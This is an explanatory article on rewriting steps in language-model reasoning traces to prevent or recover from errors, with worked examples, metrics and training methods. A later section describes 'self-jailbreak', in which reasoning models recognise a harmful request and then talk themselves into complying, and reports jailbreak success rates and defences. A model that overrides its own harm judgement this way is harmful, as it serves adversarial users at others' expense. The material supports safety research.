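# Replacement steps: rewriting part of a model's reasoning so that it continues away from an error

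## What a replacement step is, and the terms needed to study it

Language models usually reason in writing before they answer problems in mathematics, science or programming. A replacement step is a short passage, worded as if the model had written it, that replaces a step in failed reasoning. The model then continues from the corrected text. Researchers use replacement steps to test whether a failed attempt could have been saved, and as training material. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on these steps and calls them interventions.

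The solver is the model whose reasoning needs correcting. The corrector writes the replacement step, and can be the same model with extra information, a stronger model, or a person. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, and the trace is the written reasoning in it. The corrector often works from a reference solution, a known correct solution that the solver does not see.

### How a trace grows, and why a mistake stays in it

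A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible choice, draws one and adds it to the end of the text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, describes this as a chain of states and actions, where the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far and the action is the next token. Everything the model has written is therefore part of the input to everything it writes afterwards.

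Suppose a shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. What does the buyer pay? A solver writes:

1. The shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off before it adds tax.
2. 25% is a quarter, so I need a quarter of 40.
3. A quarter of 40 is 8, so the discount is 8 dollars.
4. The price after the discount is 40 − 8 = 32 dollars.
5. Tax is 10% of 32, which is 3.20, so the total is 35.20 dollars.

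The right answer is 33 dollars. Only step 3 is false. The arithmetic in steps 4 and 5 is correct but uses the wrong number from step 3, so a single error was enough to make the final answer wrong.

Errors in the text can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running sum over many turns, and set the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters. Models from Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family, did not show this effect with thinking switched on. This exception is limited, because the wrong answers were in earlier turns and the models did not refer back to them when they thought about the new one.

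Thinking models can lose accuracy when an error appears early in their own trace. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took a correct worked solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and planted the rest as the opening step of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. The test is harsh because the planted step is nearly a whole solution and the altered number is the answer. On the same group's benchmark of flawed first steps, the largest loss among eight models was 11.4%.

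Models often make mistakes for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, even though they had earlier justified them. A small intervention may be enough to help such a model recover from an error.

Inserting a replacement step is technically simple because the text of the model's turn doesn't show who wrote which words. An experimenter can delete the end of a trace, type something else there and restart generation from the edited text. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* describes an everyday version, in which a developer writes the start of Claude's reply and Claude continues it. Prefilling does not work with extended thinking, and according to Agno's *Append Trailing User Message*, a documentation page for an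 agent framework, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it. Experiments on replacement steps mostly use open-weight models, where the experimenter controls the whole input.

In all of them, feeding a text back in does not restore the exact state in which the model first produced it, because cached intermediate results and the state of the random sampler are gone, as Zhang points out. This alone may cause small differences between two sets of continuations. Running nominally identical restarts shows how much they vary.

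### Correcting the shirt trace

The prefix is the part of a trace that the corrector keeps and the solver continues from. The continuation is what the solver writes after it. In the versions below, the corrector's words are in italics and everything else is the solver's.

The corrector can reword step 2, before anything has gone wrong:

> The shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off before it adds tax. *25% is a quarter, and I can find a quarter of 40 by halving it twice.* Half of 40 is 20 and half of 20 is 10, so the discount is 10 dollars. The price is 30 dollars, the tax is 3 dollars, and the total is 33 dollars.

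Or the corrector can leave step 2 alone and replace the wrong step itself:

> The shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off before it adds tax. 25% is a quarter, so I need a quarter of 40. *A quarter of 40 is 10, since 4 × 10 = 40, so the discount is 10 dollars.* The price is 30 dollars, the tax is 3 dollars, and the total is 33 dollars.

Both of these are prevention, because the false 8 never appears in the text from which the solver continues. The corrector does more of the work in the new step 3, which does the sum, than in the reworded step 2, which suggests a method and leaves the sum to the solver. If the corrector wrote "the total is 33 dollars", the solver would have nothing left to do. Correction that does this much of the work or reveals this much of the answer is called over-steering.

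In recovery the error stays and the corrector disputes it:

> The shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off before it adds tax. 25% is a quarter, so I need a quarter of 40. A quarter of 40 is 8, so the discount is 8 dollars. *Wait, 4 × 8 is 32, not 40. A quarter of 40 is 10, so the discount is 10 dollars.* The price is 30 dollars, the tax is 3 dollars, and the total is 33 dollars.

Resampling means cutting the trace before the error and adding no text:

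> The shirt costs 40 dollars, and the shop takes 25% off before it adds tax. 25% is a quarter, so I need a quarter of 40.

The solver now samples step 3 again. It may write 10, or it may repeat the 8, since the text that led to 8 has not changed.

### Notation

The problem is $x$, the steps of the trace are $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the steps before step $t$. The solver is a probability distribution $\pi$ over text, so $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the distribution of continuations from the problem and the first $t-1$ steps. A tilde marks the corrector's text, so $\tilde{y}_s$ is a replacement step at position $s$.

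The first critical error is at step $t^*$. Yang and colleagues count a step as a critical error if it contains a factual error or logical fallacy that disrupts the line of reasoning, and no later step corrects or disputes it. In the shirt trace, $T = 5$ and $t^* = 3$. If the solver had corrected the mistake unaided in step 4, step 3 would still have been false, but it would not have been a critical error.

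| What happens to the trace | Shirt example | Distribution of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | nothing kept | $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ |
| Error left as it stands | steps 1 to 3 | $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t^*}, y_{t^*})$ |
| Resampling | steps 1 and 2 | $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t^*})$ |
| Prevention | step 1 and a new step 2, or steps 1 and 2 and a new step 3 | $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}, \tilde{y}_s)$ with $s \le t^*$ |
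| Recovery | steps 1 to 3 and a disputing step | $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<s}, \tilde{y}_s)$ with $s > t^*$ |

Prevention and recovery share a formula. All that separates them is whether $y_{t^*}$ is among the steps in $y_{<s}$.

Papers define a step differently. Yang and colleagues split the text at line breaks and number the steps from 0, whereas Liao and colleagues start a new step at each "Alternatively". *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) allows cuts only at paragraph boundaries. Step numbers from different papers are therefore not comparable, since step 50 in one experiment may be step 5 in another.

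### Measures

Suppose we sample four continuations from one prefix for each of three problems, and 0, 1 and 3 of the four reach the correct answer, respectively.

The prefix value is the share of continuations from a given prefix that succeed, so the three values are 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Average accuracy is the mean over all continuations, which is 4 of 12, or 33%. Coverage is the number of problems with at least one success, here 2 of 3. Coverage can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, with 0, 0 and 4 successes, accuracy would still be 33%, but coverage would drop to 1 of 3.

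Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it from a larger number $n$ of samples, of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that a random choice of $k$ samples contains no correct ones. For the middle problem, with $n = 4$, $c = 1$ and $k = 2$, 3 of the 6 possible pairs contain no correct sample, so pass@2 is 0.5. The simpler estimate $1 - (1 - 0.25)^2$ gives 0.44, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. Averaged over the three problems, pass@2 is 0.5 and pass@4 is two thirds, which is coverage expressed as a share.

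Coverage also sets a minimum for accuracy, because every covered problem has at least one successful rollout. For continuations that keep the wrong step, Yang and colleagues report coverage of 29 out of 334 problems with 32 rollouts each, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.27%. However, they report an accuracy of 0.0713%. The two figures would be compatible if each problem had had 128 rollouts, so the number of samples behind that baseline is uncertain.

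Measuring prefix value along a trace can show where an attempt became unlikely to succeed. Jeon and colleagues took failed traces by Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the traces they plot, the value is high at the early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. With only 16 samples, however, a prefix with a true value of 2% yields no successes about 72% of the time, so a measured value of zero does not mean that the prefix has no chance of success.

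### Two kinds of training, and what a failed trace teaches

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make each token of a chosen text more probable given the tokens before it. In symbols, it lowers $-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Fine-tuning the solver on steps 1 and 2 of the shirt trace followed by the corrected step 3 makes "10" more likely after "a quarter of 40 is", and "8" less likely. Text is on-policy if the solver would be likely to write it and off-policy if not, as with a mathematician's terse proof. Fitting off-policy text moves the model further from what it usually writes.

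Reinforcement learning from final answers needs no chosen text. The solver makes several rollouts of the same problem, and a checker gives each a reward $r$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the widely used method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), each rollout then gets an advantage, its reward minus the average of its group of $n$:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

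Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to $A_i$. If one shirt rollout in four reaches 33, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Many versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If all four rollouts fail, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The update multiplies each rollout's gradient by zero, and the solver learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves the same for any group with equal rewards, though other terms in the optimiser may not be zero. The advantages are also zero when every rollout succeeds, but then the solver has little left to learn from the problem.

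Silent groups are common on hard problems. A solver that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail all 16 rollouts of a group about 85% of the time. On the Olympiad-level problems that Yang and colleagues collected, more than 80% of groups contained no success at the start of training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the dead zone. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) filters out such groups and samples other problems until the batch is full. This saves computation, but for now the solver doesn't train on the problems it cannot solve.

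The lack of a training signal comes from the reward rule, and other rules avoid it. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) gives wrong answers different rewards according to the model's confidence in them. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) ranks wrong rollouts by how closely the model's internal activity resembles that in correct ones. Both methods grade failures against each other, but neither gives the solver an example of a successful attempt at that problem. A replacement step can provide one if its continuation succeeds.

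Groups with mixed results have a different problem. Every token in the failed shirt trace gets −0.25, so training discourages the wrong step 3 and equally discourages steps 1 and 2, which were right. Working out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as attempts get longer. Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, and all the tokens in an attempt share one number. Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step, so training on a typical failure also discourages dozens of correct steps.

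In principle, prefix values can show which step is to blame. Suppose 12 of 16 continuations from steps 1 and 2 reach the correct answer of 33 dollars, but only 2 of 16 do so once step 3 is added. Step 3 has then lowered the value from 0.75 to 0.125. Doing this for every step of a 100-step trace takes 1,600 continuations. Process reward models, which are trained to score steps directly, don't need these continuations when they are used, but training them takes a lot of data. Both methods only identify a bad step, and someone must still find a better one. A corrector who names the bad step and rewrites it does both.

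### The origin in imitation learning

The same problem arose earlier in robotics. The simplest way to teach a machine from an expert is to record what the expert does in each situation and train the machine to copy it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this can fail. Suppose the machine errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of the expert's route. One error can put it in a situation the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow for the rest of the task. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow as $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, that is up to 25 expected mistakes instead of 0.5.

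Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. DAgger adds those answers to the training data, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In a kart-racing game, extra laps by the expert did not help a plain imitator, because the laps were all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. The learner trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them.

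The bound in DAgger's guarantee grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the shirt example, $u$ is tiny because one sentence can correct the error. It is much less clear whether $u$ is also small for a false lemma that a long proof has already begun to build on.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapts DAgger to human experts, who label badly when they must give commands without real control of the vehicle. A human driver watches the novice policy drive, takes over when the car enters an unsafe state, steers it back to safety and then returns control. Only the driver's actions while in control become training data. On a road with stationary cars to avoid, the resulting policy collided less often and left the road less often than policies trained with DAgger or plain imitation.

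In a reasoning trace, the prefix is the situation, the next step is the action and the corrector is the expert. The human driver's rescue corresponds to recovery, because the car is already in trouble when the rescue begins. Prevention has no counterpart in driving, because a driver can't undo the last three seconds the way text can be cut. Yang and colleagues, who name both methods as forerunners, also replace the human expert with the solver itself, which is given a reference solution.

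Agents that edit files or run programs are closer to the car, and researchers are using DAgger again to train them. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) repeatedly collects rollouts from a mixture of student and teacher and trains the student on the teacher's labels. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) starts a software task with the student model and switches to an expert model at a random turn. The expert continues from the student's history, including its mistakes, without being told that another model wrote it.

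## Prevention: replacing a step at or before the first error

With prevention, the solver continues from a text that doesn't contain the mistake. In the shirt example, the false 8 is gone, so the solver can't build on it and doesn't have to correct it. Writing that text requires finding the error and knowing what should replace it. It isn't obvious that a model can do either for a problem it has already failed a hundred times. Yang and colleagues argue that it can if it is given a reference solution.

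### The argument for prevention

Yang and colleagues' first premise is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A solver working on an Olympiad problem must find the right idea among many wrong ones, while a corrector given the failed trace and a correct solution only has to find where the two diverge. They liken this to a "diff", a programmer's comparison of two versions of a file, and expect a model to be able to do it even for problems it cannot solve. The comparison also takes much less compute than measuring prefix values along the trace, because the corrector reads the trace once and returns both the position of the error and a better step.

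Yang and colleagues' second premise is that later errors often follow from the first, so they have the corrector rewrite only the first critical error and let the solver redo everything after it. In the shirt trace, steps 4 and 5 need no separate correction, because the solver subtracts and adds tax correctly once it has the right discount. If most traces are like this, rewriting a few sentences can fix an attempt of several hundred steps. The replacements were typically shorter than 200 tokens, while full rollouts averaged nearly 7,000.

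These premises support correcting the first error, but they don't show that it should be removed. A corrector could instead leave the error in the trace and dispute it in the next step. The reason to remove it is that, in the experiments with planted errors, wrong text in the context made further wrong answers more likely. Prevention leaves no such text in the prefix to lead the solver back to the wrong path.

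### The instructions to the corrector

Yang and colleagues give the corrector the role of a mathematician teaching an Olympiad class. They provide the problem and the reference solution, usually a short human-written summary, and first ask the corrector to solve the problem step by step using the summary as a guide. They then present the failed trace as an attempt by a student in the class.

The corrector then writes a verification log, going through the attempt one numbered substep at a time to quote the relevant text and judge it. Correct substeps need only a brief justification, but errors and gaps need a detailed explanation.

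For each fault in the log, the corrector applies the two tests for a critical error. The first is whether the fault is a disruptive factual or logical error, which the instructions illustrate with the fallacy of concluding that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. The second is whether the error goes uncorrected, so the corrector has to read ahead for remarks in which the solver doubts or disputes its own claim. Reasoning models often try an idea, reject it and move on, so a corrector that stopped at the first false sentence would often repair a path that the solver later abandoned. Because of the second test, all of Yang and colleagues' measurements concern mistakes that the solver did not catch by itself.

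Next, the corrector drafts the new step. It writes from the student's perspective and sketches the way towards the solution without giving the exact answer. It then asks itself three questions, and must revise the draft if the answer to any of them is yes:

1. Does the step contain the exact answer?
2. Does it lack a key insight needed to solve the problem?
3. Does it come later than the substep with the first critical error?

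The third question rules out recovery. It allows a replacement at the error itself, and in the experiments the new step replaces the wrong one, so $s = t^*$. However, the corrector checks the position against its own judgment of where the error is. If it has placed the error too late, the draft passes and the real error stays in the prefix. The first two questions also conflict with each other. Some problems depend on one hard insight, and a step that contains it leaves the solver little to do, which is one way over-steering happens.

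Yang and colleagues used an outside oracle as the corrector in *Patching Gaps In LLM Reasoning With Interventional Training*, an earlier version of the work. They argued that feedback on one step is much easier to obtain than a complete reasoning trace. They also describe an earlier prompt for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that still allowed recovery. Gemini kept the same kind of log and applied the same two tests, but then had to list every existing step that it could usefully rewrite. A rewritten step could come early enough to avoid the error, or it could come later, point out the mistake and correct it. If a whole region of the trace was suitable, Gemini had to offer a replacement for each step in it. The prompt contained no ban on the final answer and no self-check, and Gemini's own solutions served as references.

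The later prompt allows only one replacement, at or before the error, and no experiment supports that change. For both correctors, Yang and colleagues report continuations that start from the correct prefix plus the new step. They never compare a replacement before the error with one after it on the same traces.

### A worked example

Yang and colleagues print one full response by the self-correcting model. In the problem, an infinite sequence of integers is not eventually periodic, meaning that it never settles into a repeating pattern. The task is to find the smallest possible number of different runs of 2,025 consecutive terms in such a sequence.

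The solver claimed that if there are only finitely many different runs, the sequence must eventually repeat. It concluded that the number must be infinite, and wrote well over a hundred more steps on that basis before answering "infinity".

The claim is false. In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, …, the gaps between the ones keep growing, so it never repeats. But it contains only zeros and ones, so it has at most $2^{2025}$ different runs.

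The true minimum is much smaller. Let $p(k)$ be the number of different runs of length $k$. Every run has a next term, so $p(k+1)$ is at least $p(k)$. If the two were equal and finite, each run of length $k$ would have only one possible next term. Some run must appear twice, so the sequence would loop from there. In a sequence that never enters a loop, $p(k)$ therefore grows by at least 1 each time $k$ increases by 1. Since $p(1)$ is at least 2, $p(k)$ is at least $k+1$. The Fibonacci word, a sequence of two symbols, has exactly $k+1$ runs of every length $k$, so the answer is 2,026.

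The corrector put the critical error at substep 14 and replaced that substep with a passage that suggests using only zeros and ones, mentions the Fibonacci word and its $k+1$ runs, and includes the question "Can you think of a way to construct such a sequence?" This corrects the error by removing the claim on which the rest of the trace depends and pointing to a sequence that refutes it.

The response also has several faults. In the log, the corrector accepts the false claim for sequences with finitely many values, then refutes it with a sequence of that kind. In the new step, it adds that every run in the Fibonacci word "appears exactly once in a certain pattern", although each run appears infinitely often. The formula $k+1$ gives away the answer, since the solver only has to add 1 to 2,025, but the draft passed the self-check because it doesn't contain the number 2,026. The closing question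 sounds like a teacher's rather than a student's. Finally, the corrector traces the false claim to substeps 10 to 14 in the log, but the new step goes in at 14, so the solver may be continuing from text that still contains the start of the mistake.

A corrector can evidently write a useful step without understanding the problem well, since the reference solution supplies the idea.

### What the replacements achieved

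For the main test, Yang and colleagues used 334 Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The solver throughout was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model that had failed all 128 of its earlier attempts at each problem. They sampled 32 continuations per problem from each kind of prefix and counted the problems that the model solved at least once.

| What the solver continues from | Corrector | Problems solved, of 334 | Accuracy |
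|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | none | 40 | 0.0984% |
| Trace up to and including the error | none | 29 | 0.0713% |
| Correct prefix and a new step | the solver, without a reference solution | 47 | 0.171% |
| Correct prefix and a new step | the solver, with a reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
| Correct prefix and a new step | Qwen3-4B, with a reference solution | 73 | 2.65% |
| Correct prefix and a new step | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, with a reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

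The solver reached the answer on 80 problems when it continued from its own replacement step, compared with 29 when it continued from the error. Removing the error without replacing it hardly helped, so the improvement came from the new text.

Yang and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy from 0.0713% to 1.56% as a 22-fold increase. That figure is doubtful because, as already noted, the baseline's accuracy doesn't match its 29 solved problems. If there were 32 continuations per problem, the increase was at most about sixfold. If there were 128, the 22-fold figure is correct, but the baseline solved fewer problems despite having four times as many chances at each. The accuracies for fresh attempts and for replacements without a reference solution have the same flaw. The problem counts are safer to rely on because they don't exaggerate the benefit of a replacement in either case.

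Fresh attempts solved 40 problems that the solver had failed 128 times each, so "unsolved" here means rarely solved. If the solver gets a problem right once in a hundred attempts, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 28% chance of solving the problem at least once in 32 new ones. Since anyone with a failed trace can also just start again, the fairer practical comparison is 80 problems against 40, a doubling.

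A larger corrector from the same family raised the number of rescued problems to 101. Qwen3-4B is the same size as the solver but was built more for reasoning than for following instructions. As corrector, it sometimes began solving the problem in the middle of the comparison or left out the tags that mark the new step. Its replacements rescued 73 problems instead of 80, and Yang and colleagues conclude from this that following instructions is critical. A difference of seven problems is weak evidence for that, and continuations from Qwen3-4B's replacements succeeded more often overall, at 2.65% against 1.56%.

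These results only partly support the premise that later errors follow from the first. More than 98% of continuations from the solver's own replacements still failed, and the 80 rescued problems averaged about two successes in 32 continuations each. Repairing the first error therefore let the solver reach the answer on some problems, but it usually went wrong again. This is not very surprising on Olympiad problems, where a correct start still leaves much to prove. The shirt example is very different, because all the later steps come out right once step 3 is corrected.

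The earlier trials with Gemini showed a smaller gain over fresh attempts. The solver was e3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the test set was 235 problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. Fresh attempts solved 98 of them, and continuations from Gemini's replacements solved 145. Fresh attempts probably did so well because 32 failed attempts was a weaker screen.

Yang and colleagues then applied self-correction to the whole pool from which they built their training set. Of the 4,048 hard problems, 1,076 had at least one successful continuation in 32, while nearly three quarters had none. In some of those failures the corrector may have misjudged the error, and in others its step may have been sound but the solver could not finish. The 1,076 may overstate the effect of the corrections, because there is no count of how many problems in the pool would have been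 solved by fresh attempts, and problems from the two largest sources needed only 64 failed attempts to be included.

### How much the reference solution contributes

Without the reference solution, the corrector must judge the trace on its merits. Its replacements then solved 47 problems, 18 more than continuing from the error and 7 more than starting afresh. With the reference solution, its replacements solved another 33. According to the printed accuracies, more than 90% of the improvement over the erroneous trace came with the reference solution.

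This narrows the first premise. A small model evidently finds it much easier to compare an attempt with a correct solution than to solve the problem. The results are much weaker evidence that it can check an argument when it has nothing to compare it with. Yang and colleagues call the reference solution critical to the quality of the replacements, and suggest training models in verification so that they might eventually not need it.

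A model that knows the right answer can still fail to find the first false step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this on 237 step-by-step solutions that three frontier models wrote to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They labelled the first false step in each flawed solution using annotations by physicists and two language models, one of which had also written a third of the solutions. Eight models then looked for errors, with and without the correct final answer. Having the answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. It helped much less with locating the first error. The share of flawed solutions in which a model named the first false step rose only from 0.261 to 0.379, while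 the share in which it named a later step rose from 0.209 to 0.347.

Yang and colleagues' corrector should do better than this because it sees a worked solution, which gives it much more information than a final answer would. Flagging an error too late is still a particular danger for prevention. If the corrector of the shirt trace flags step 4 as the first error and rewrites it, the false 8 remains in the prefix. The corrector doesn't know that the 8 is false, so the new step doesn't correct it, and the rewrite neither prevents the error nor recovers from it. Yang and colleagues judge their corrector by whether continuations succeed, which doesn't show how often this happens.

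There may be no single right step to replace. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43% of the time, and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. Yeadon and colleagues set a simpler task than Yang and colleagues by asking for the first false statement instead of the one that derails the solution, which they considered harder to judge reliably. A false statement doesn't always derail the solution. Among 24 solutions that contained an error and still reached the right answer, eight errors were in side explorations or were later repaired by the solver, and another seven were in claims that the answer didn't need.

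A wrong reference does more damage. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of flawed solutions that models flagged fell by 66 percentage points. Models now passed more than half of the solutions in which, without a reference answer, they had located the first error exactly. When the experimenters paired sound solutions with a false answer, models flagged many of them, and in 83% of the newly flagged solutions they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A corrector misled in this way would replace a correct step with a mistake. This could happen in practice, since Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. Yang and colleagues generated some of their references with Gemini. Sampling continuations would not expose a wrong reference if the checker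 marks them against it.

### Hints as another use of the same information

One can show the solver part of the reference solution in advance instead of correcting a failed trace. Yang and colleagues create these hints by cutting the reference solution at a random point within its first third and putting the opening part after the problem. A hint gives the solver a direction, but it comes long before most of the errors. A longer hint would cover more of the solution, but the solver might simply rely on it.

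Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 176 problems with 16 continuations each. The solver got 11 problems right when given a hint and the correct prefix of the failed trace, and 18 when given its own replacement step and no hint. Accuracy was 2.38% and 3.05%, respectively. The test was biased against hints because it used only problems on which 16 attempts with hints had all failed. A fair comparison would need problems chosen without regard to either method.

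With both a hint and a replacement step, the solver got 25 problems right and accuracy rose to 4.62%. That is seven more problems than with the replacement step alone, even though the set was chosen because hints had failed on it. It seems that either the hint and the step supply different parts of what the solver lacks, or the solver simply does better when it sees more of the reference solution.

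### Correcting the solver while it writes

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *MInTRL*, intervene during an attempt, whereas Yang and colleagues wait until it has failed. The solver writes a chunk of up to 512 tokens in mathematics or 128 in programming, and the corrector reviews it. The solver continues if the chunk is sound. Otherwise, the corrector identifies the earliest wrong step, discards everything from there on and writes a replacement of at most 64 tokens before the solver resumes. The corrector can review each attempt up to four times.

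Correcting a trace while the solver is still writing it avoids thousands of tokens of reasoning that rest on a mistake. It also gives the corrector several chances to intervene, which matters if solvers tend to go wrong again after the first repair. However, the corrector can't read ahead, so it can't apply Yang and colleagues' second test, which is whether the solver later corrects the error by itself. It will therefore sometimes remove a mistake that the solver was about to notice.

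In most of these experiments, the corrector was a stronger model than the solver, but Chen and colleagues also used one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, in both roles. As corrector, it received context that it didn't have as solver, much as Yang and colleagues' corrector receives the reference solution. After training on the corrected attempts, it averaged 52.3% on three mathematics competitions with one version of the method and 48.5% with the other, compared with 47.3% after ordinary GRPO. Chen and colleagues also used a different training objective, which could account for some or all of the difference.

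### Replacing unsafe steps

The same operation works on reasoning that is dangerous instead of false. A reasoning model may reason its way to answering a request it should refuse, and once the trace contains the decision to help, the rest of the trace builds on it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, examined such failures on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial requests. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the harm early in its reasoning and then overridden that judgement, which they call self-jailbreak. It might conclude, for instance, that the user was probably a student or that a warning at the end would be enough.

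That finding suggests where prevention can intervene, because the start of the trace is sound and the error begins at an identifiable point. Mao and colleagues divide each trace into risk awareness, risk analysis and response strategy. In their method, Safety Recomposition, a classifier first identifies the kind of self-jailbreak that occurred. Given that label, the original model keeps the first part and rewrites the other two. The rewritten traces then serve as training data.

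Other methods act while the model is answering. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a system for models that reason about images and text. A separate safety model scores each proposed step. If the score is too low, SafeThink rejects the step and has the reasoning model write a new one after the words "Wait, think safely". This is prevention because the unsafe step is removed from the text, although the phrase sounds like recovery. On one set of attacks, SafeThink reduced the success rate against LlamaV-o1 from 63.33% to 5.74%, and on another it reduced the rate against R1-Onevision from 69.07% to 5.65%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough.

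SafeThink uses the same three words for every request, whereas a replacement step in mathematics must contain something specific to the problem. Ghosal and colleagues argue that these models still have safe continuations available but rarely produce them under attack, so a reminder is sufficient. The reminder must mention safety, since "Wait, think again" did not lift the next steps above the threshold. A small model that has failed an Olympiad problem 128 times needs an idea that a general reminder won't supply. The SafeThink numbers call for some caution because Ghosal and colleagues chose their phrase on samples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing.

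Correctors in this field also differ in how much information they are given. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, the corrector is told what the risk is and what safe behaviour would look like, then writes the thought the agent should have had. This information is close to a reference solution. *SFCoT* (2026) uses only safety scores. It keeps steps that score high and ends the reasoning at a clearly unsafe one. For a doubtful step, it generates and scores several paraphrases, and has the step rewritten if the scores vary widely. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) inserts a safety reminder without waiting for an unsafe step. The reminder goes where the model finishes defining the problem and starts to explore answers, because harmful steps mostly come later.

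Mao and colleagues come closest to comparing prevention with recovery. Alongside Safety Recomposition, they tested Safety Backtrack, which keeps the unsafe reasoning and adds a self-check that corrects it before the final response. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on each kind of trace and averaged the success rate of harmful requests over five tests:

| Solver | Before training | Unsafe part rewritten | Unsafe part kept, self-check added |
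|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.72% | 11.46% | 11.48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.28% | 8.00% | 8.71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.81% | 6.13% | 9.88% |

Rewriting was clearly better than the self-check only for the largest model. That model also kept slightly more of its reasoning ability with rewriting, averaging 84.9% on four mathematics, science and programming tests, against 83.6% with the self-check. The two smaller models had slightly higher reasoning scores with the self-check. But the two methods differed in more than the position of the correction. Mao and colleagues trained the solver on the whole of each rewritten trace, but in the self-check version they trained it only on the self-check and the response, so that it would not learn the unsafe reasoning. The figures also describe models after training, and don't show which correction would more often have saved a given trace.

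## Recovery: keeping the error and adding a step that disputes it

A deployed solver has no corrector to remove its errors and can't delete what it has written, so it can repair a mistake only by disputing it in a later step.

### The argument for recovery

Fine-tuning on the prevention version of the shirt trace makes the solver more likely to write 10 in step 3, but gives it no example of what to write after an 8. If the solver still writes 8 one time in fifty, it is no better at recovering in those cases than it was before fine-tuning.

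A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a step introduces an error and $r$ the chance that the solver then repairs it. If steps are independent and a repair undoes all the damage, an attempt of $T$ steps ends without a lasting error with probability

$$\bigl(1 - \epsilon(1 - r)\bigr)^T$$

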